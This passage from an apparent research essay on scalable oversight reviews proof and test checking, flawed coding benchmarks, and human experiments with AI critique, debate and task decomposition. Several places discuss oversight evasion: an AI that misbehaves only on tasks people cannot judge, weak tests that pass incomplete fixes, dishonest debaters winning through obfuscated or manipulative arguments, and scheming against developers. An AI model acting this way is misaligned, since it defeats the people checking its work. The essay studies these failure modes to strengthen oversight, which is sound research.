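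*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the faulty proof dated from 1986 and that one of its main claims fails for a group called PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom repaired the proof by proving a new theorem, with help from two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Mathematicians had announced the classification as complete in 1983, but filling an earlier gap took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

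For decades, human checkers were right about the conclusion but missed a serious fault in the argument. They may have had good reasons to believe the conclusion besides the written proof, since specialists also test a theorem against examples and use it in other work, where a false result would tend to cause problems. This helps explain how experts can rely on a literature that contains mistakes. It is less reassuring about long arguments from an AI system on an unfamiliar question, because nobody has spent decades using the result.

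Shorter papers contain undetected errors too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It reported mistakes in five, all of which he confirmed. One was in a paper he had co-written, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, so more than five of the papers may contain errors.

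### Specifications and tests

Lean can also check that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do. Wentworth objected that writing the specification can be as much work as writing the code. How much work it is depends on the program.

Sorting has a short specification. The output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second condition is needed because a program that always returned an empty list would meet the first. The specification for a payroll program, however, has to cover every tax band, every kind of leave and what happens when someone changes jobs mid-month, so it may be as long as the program and just as easy to get wrong.

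Programmers usually write tests instead. Each test gives an input and the result it should produce. A set of tests is a partial specification, and even experts find it hard to write a good one. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that many companies used to measure AI models. Each problem requires a change to a real project and comes with tests for checking the result. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review every problem to remove those with unfair tests.

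OpenAI then examined 138 of the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, although that name never appeared in the problem. In another 18.8% the tests covered things nobody had asked for. One problem described a single fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

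OpenAI looked only at problems that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and three reviewers had approved each of them.

Those tests rejected good work, but a test that accepts bad work is a greater danger for oversight. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that for 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

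### What a maintainer would accept

Even good tests can't cover a requirement nobody thought to state. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, writes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models still struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Its benchmark therefore grades each change on whether the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would merge it.

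The grading combines hidden tests with a scoring guide written by maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes an earlier version, the guide also covers whether a change follows the project's conventions and leaves its other functions working. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero. When version 2.0 launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version.

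Making these tasks checkable took a lot of work. More than 20 maintainers worked on the original benchmark and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. That is a full working week from someone who knows the project well. The effort makes sense for a benchmark because every new model can attempt the same task. But a person supervising an AI system usually has a new task each time, and preparing such a check could take longer than doing the task.

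### What people still have to supply

This kind of checking best suits tasks where success can be defined exactly, in far less space than a solution takes. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while its formal proof has 13 million lines. Factoring, sorting, and counterexamples that can be written down also qualify. The checker must know what the statement means and whether it is the one they care about, but doesn't need the strategic knowledge to find the solution. Similarly, in the studies of students, conceptual knowledge predicted who would check proofs well, but strategic knowledge didn't.

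In experimental science, even a precisely stated claim has to be tested by experiment. For example, a chemist who predicts that a compound will stop a certain reaction has to run the reaction with the compound to find out. If AI reduces the work of producing hypotheses more than the work of running experiments, scientists will have a growing backlog of untested ideas, and more of their work will be testing.

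For other work, the hard part is stating what a test should check. A maintainer can often tell that a change doesn't belong in a project, even if they couldn't have written the rule in advance. The alignment research that Carlsmith calls conceptual has the same problem. A proof assistant could check a theorem about a safety plan, but researchers would first have to agree on a formal definition of safety for that plan.

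## Whether help lets people check work beyond their own ability

Scalable oversight methods are for work that has no certificate or exact test. Their supporters can accept that people would check such work badly by themselves, because the methods change what a person has to check. In Leike's example of a bug that is hard to find but easy to confirm, an AI system points to the line and gives an input that makes the code fail, so the reviewer judges one claim instead of a whole program.

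### Three ways to shorten a check

Suppose an AI system reports that 1,000 receipts add up to $48,210. Adding them up again would take a person hours. In critique, an AI critic looks for errors that the person can then check. It might report that the system read receipt 612 as $81 instead of $18, which the person can confirm in seconds. If the critic reports no errors, however, the person can't tell whether the total is right or the critic missed something.

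Decomposition splits the work into parts that people can judge separately. Forty people could each add up 25 receipts, and one more could add the forty subtotals. This doesn't reduce the total work, but each part is short.

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers, and the person checks only the point on which they disagree. Say the second system claims the total is $48,147. Each system gives a subtotal for the first 500 receipts and another for the last 500. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about the subtotal for at least one half. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the person reads.

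Debates about arguments are less mechanical. Suppose an AI system offers argument (d), the faulty proof from Selden and Selden's study, to a judge who couldn't prove the theorem. A second system disputes the step from "n² is a multiple of 3" to "n = 3m" by showing that the same step fails for 4, since 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 but 6 is not. The judge can confirm this with simple arithmetic. The first system replies that the step is correct for 3 because 3 is prime. That is true, but the second system points out that the argument never uses this fact and assumes what it had to prove.

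Because of the debate, the judge doesn't have to search for the fault, but to give the right verdict, the judge still has to understand that a true statement can be an unjustified step. A judge who doesn't understand this might side with the first system, which ended with a true remark about 3.

Leike hopes to extend what people can judge level by level. People can judge first-level tasks alone. They can judge second-level tasks with an assistant that learned from first-level tasks, third-level tasks with one that learned from second-level tasks, and so on. He puts writing a large program on the second level, provided the assistant finds all the bugs. He doesn't know how people would tell which level a task is on, and therefore when to trust the assistant. An AI system might learn to tell a task's level before people do, and then misbehave only on tasks they can't judge.

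### Experiments with critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an OpenAI model to criticise summaries. They asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long texts. Some people worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries contained a fault the writer had planted to mislead readers. People working alone found the planted fault 27% of the time, compared with 45% for people who saw the model's criticisms.

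The checkers could have written these summaries themselves, as people from the same pool did for the study. Saunders and colleagues say that the task isn't very hard for people and takes them up to about ten minutes. The criticisms therefore made up for limited attention rather than a lack of ability. Even with the criticisms, people overlooked more than half of the planted faults.

A critic can also pass on only the faults it can put into words. To measure this limit, Saunders and colleagues compared three scores for the same model:

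- the average quality of its summaries;
- the quality when the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to have a flaw;
- the quality when it criticised both summaries and the researchers kept the one whose criticism people found less serious.

If the second score is higher than the first, the model can tell its better summaries from its worse ones. If the second is also higher than the third, the model can tell that a summary is poor but can't always show a person why. Saunders and colleagues found both gaps, and the gap between the second and third scores was no smaller in larger models. Results varied across four artificial tasks, and on one of them, adding six-digit numbers, the criticisms worked better than the model's own ratings. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap may have changed. Where it exists, a person who relies on a model's explanations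 will miss some faults that the model could have detected.

OpenAI later trained a model to criticise code, and Leike describes the results in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model became better at finding bugs that people had inserted. The researchers then tested whether it helped human reviewers who couldn't run the code or write tests tell working solutions from faulty ones. Reviewers with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike calls the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". His account doesn't separate reviewers who could have written the code from those who couldn't, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have settled whether critiques help people check work beyond their own ability.

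The same talk describes a way to make the solutions themselves easier to judge. One model learned to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, another learned to write convincing wrong ones, and a small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people judged the solutions more accurately and in less time. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit people to 45 seconds, so the checkers lacked time rather than the ability to solve them.

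### Debates about stories

Most of the early debate experiments used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question to look at the story. Workers who also saw quotations supporting each answer did better. Adding a written argument for each answer did not improve their results further.

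The arguments in that study didn't respond to each other. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges still did no better than with only the story and the quotations.

Two later studies hid the story from the judges, who saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and 21 human judges. Both studies compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

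| Study | What the judges saw | Correct without arguments | Correct with one adviser | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, follow-up | Quotations, plus the story for five minutes | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what the debaters quoted | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Only what the debaters quoted | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
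| Khan and colleagues | Only what the debaters quoted | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without help, but nearly all their judges began by giving the two answers about equal chances.

The results differ partly because the judges started with different amounts of information. Judges who had the story and the best quotations were already right three quarters of the time, and the arguments gave them little new evidence. Judges who couldn't see the story depended on the debate for all they knew about it. Some of the benefit of debate in the later studies may therefore come from the quotations, but not all of it, because Michael and colleagues' single advisers quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did, yet the judges they advised did worse. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote passages that a single adviser could leave out to avoid being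 exposed.

The skill of the debaters also seems to matter. GPT-4 often reused quotations, and judges thought it responded poorly to its opponent. Khan and colleagues used a later version and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Even so, when their judges chose wrongly in a debate, the most common reason was a weak case for the right answer.

These experiments don't show that debate helps people judge work beyond their own ability. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the same people both judged and debated, so the judges could have answered the questions if they had been allowed to read the story. Khan and colleagues say that their stronger and weaker sides differed only in access to information. They also had judges read whole debates, whereas in the original proposal for debate, the judge settles only one small part, as in the example of the receipts.

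### Judges who lack the knowledge

In Anthropic's 2022 study, people who chatted with an unreliable AI model answered difficult questions better than either they or the model did alone. But people can achieve this without checking anything. Suppose someone knows the answers to half the questions and copies the model on the rest. If the model is right about 70% of those, the person will get 85% right overall. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and suggests that some people did this. On factual questions, those who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, although they may have talked longer about the questions they found hard.

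The same paper reports an experiment with 192 people in which this strategy should have been less useful. Each person answered one two-option question on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% of the time after questioning an AI model. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it.

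Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They weren't reliably more accurate overall, but they did better on questions the model had got wrong. Each participant faced one such question, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Of these 72, 40 had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. So people without the relevant knowledge detected the model's mistake by questioning it only about a fifth of the time.

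More recent debate studies also use judges who lack knowledge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had beliefs about Covid-19 judged factual claims about it, and were right 70.1% of the time after reading AI debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten technologies that few people know much about, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no document hidden from the judges.

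Carro and colleagues had about half the judges start with a false belief about the technology. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the adviser was wrong half the time, so anyone who always agreed would have scored 50%.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the judges began below the 50% they could have scored by guessing. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. So the result is better evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs than that it lets people identify the truth. The knowledge the judges lacked was mainly factual, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experiment didn't test whether they could follow an argument that needs unfamiliar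 concepts.

Debate can also mislead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

All these debate experiments asked judges to choose between two answers, so a judge's unaided score measures how often they could pick the right answer, not whether they could have produced it.

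*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing people on work they couldn't have produced. The study's 19 non-experts could solve medium-difficulty programming problems but hardly any difficult ones. Its 11 experts could solve the difficult ones, and six of them had won medals in national or international competitions. Both groups tried to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Sometimes they received a version of the program that an AI system had split into short functions, each with a description of its purpose.

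| Group | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, split program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts with the split programs did about as well as experts without them. One program became easier to repair because two of its special cases now had their own functions, which helped people notice that a third case was missing.

A repair counted only if the program then passed every test, which is hard to achieve by luck. People also could not succeed by trusting GPT-4's solution, because it was faulty. Of the experiments described here, this is the strongest evidence that help can make up for missing skill. But the non-experts were already capable programmers. The study shows that they could repair more programs with help, but since every program they received needed fixing, it did not test whether they could tell a correct program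 from a faulty one.

The result may not extend to work that is harder to split. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting work helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but predicts that experts will still disagree about some parts of alignment research. For example, someone might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a later model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). If they misjudge this, any safety argument that relies on the experiment could fail, even if they judge every other part correctly.

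### Arguments with no fault anyone can point to

Critique and debate both depend on someone finding the fault. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues, who had been running debates between people about physics problems, described how this can fail. In what they called the obfuscated-arguments problem, an argument is wrong but neither debater can show that any particular step is wrong.

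Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, and each step is 99% likely to hold. The chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails about 63% of the time. But if the honest debater can't tell which steps are weak, any step they challenge has a 99% chance of being sound. A judge who decides the debate by checking only that step will nearly always side with the dishonest debater.

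The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because a sound one may look the same. An expert might know that all 100 steps of an argument are correct, while a judge who is only 99% sure of each step would give the whole argument a 37% chance of being correct.

The problem can arise even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false. Some quick calculations show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose both debaters have done such a calculation for a number that is the product of two enormous primes, but neither can factor it. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims about the ranges is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which.

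In this example the honest debater could instead show the judge the calculation. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which builds on this kind of option. The honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the judge needs much less. If the honest debater sets out a step-by-step calculation, the dishonest one has to dispute a particular step, which the judge can check. This doesn't help if the honest debater has good reason to doubt a claim but no such calculation to offer.

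In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another reply, called prover–estimator debate, which Carro and colleagues list as a way to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true, but doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example of the primes, the estimator can give each range a 1% chance of containing a factor. The prover can't factor the number either, so they can't show which estimates are wrong.

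The guarantee behind this method holds only if small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. A long proof in which every step is essential can fail this condition. If the estimated probability of each of 100 steps drops from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion drops from 100% to 37%, and the prover would have to convince the judge that such small differences are mistakes. A proof assistant could check the steps of a mathematical proof instead, but many other long arguments can't be checked this way.

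These replies are mathematical results about idealized debates, and real judges make mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 showing that a dishonest debater could win if the judge makes systematic errors, and suggesting that a varied jury might reduce this risk. Their own experiment offers some support for juries. When they combined the verdicts of several human judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. But a vote can cancel out only mistakes that the judges don't share, so adding more judges won't help if none of them understands why a proof can't assume its own conclusion.
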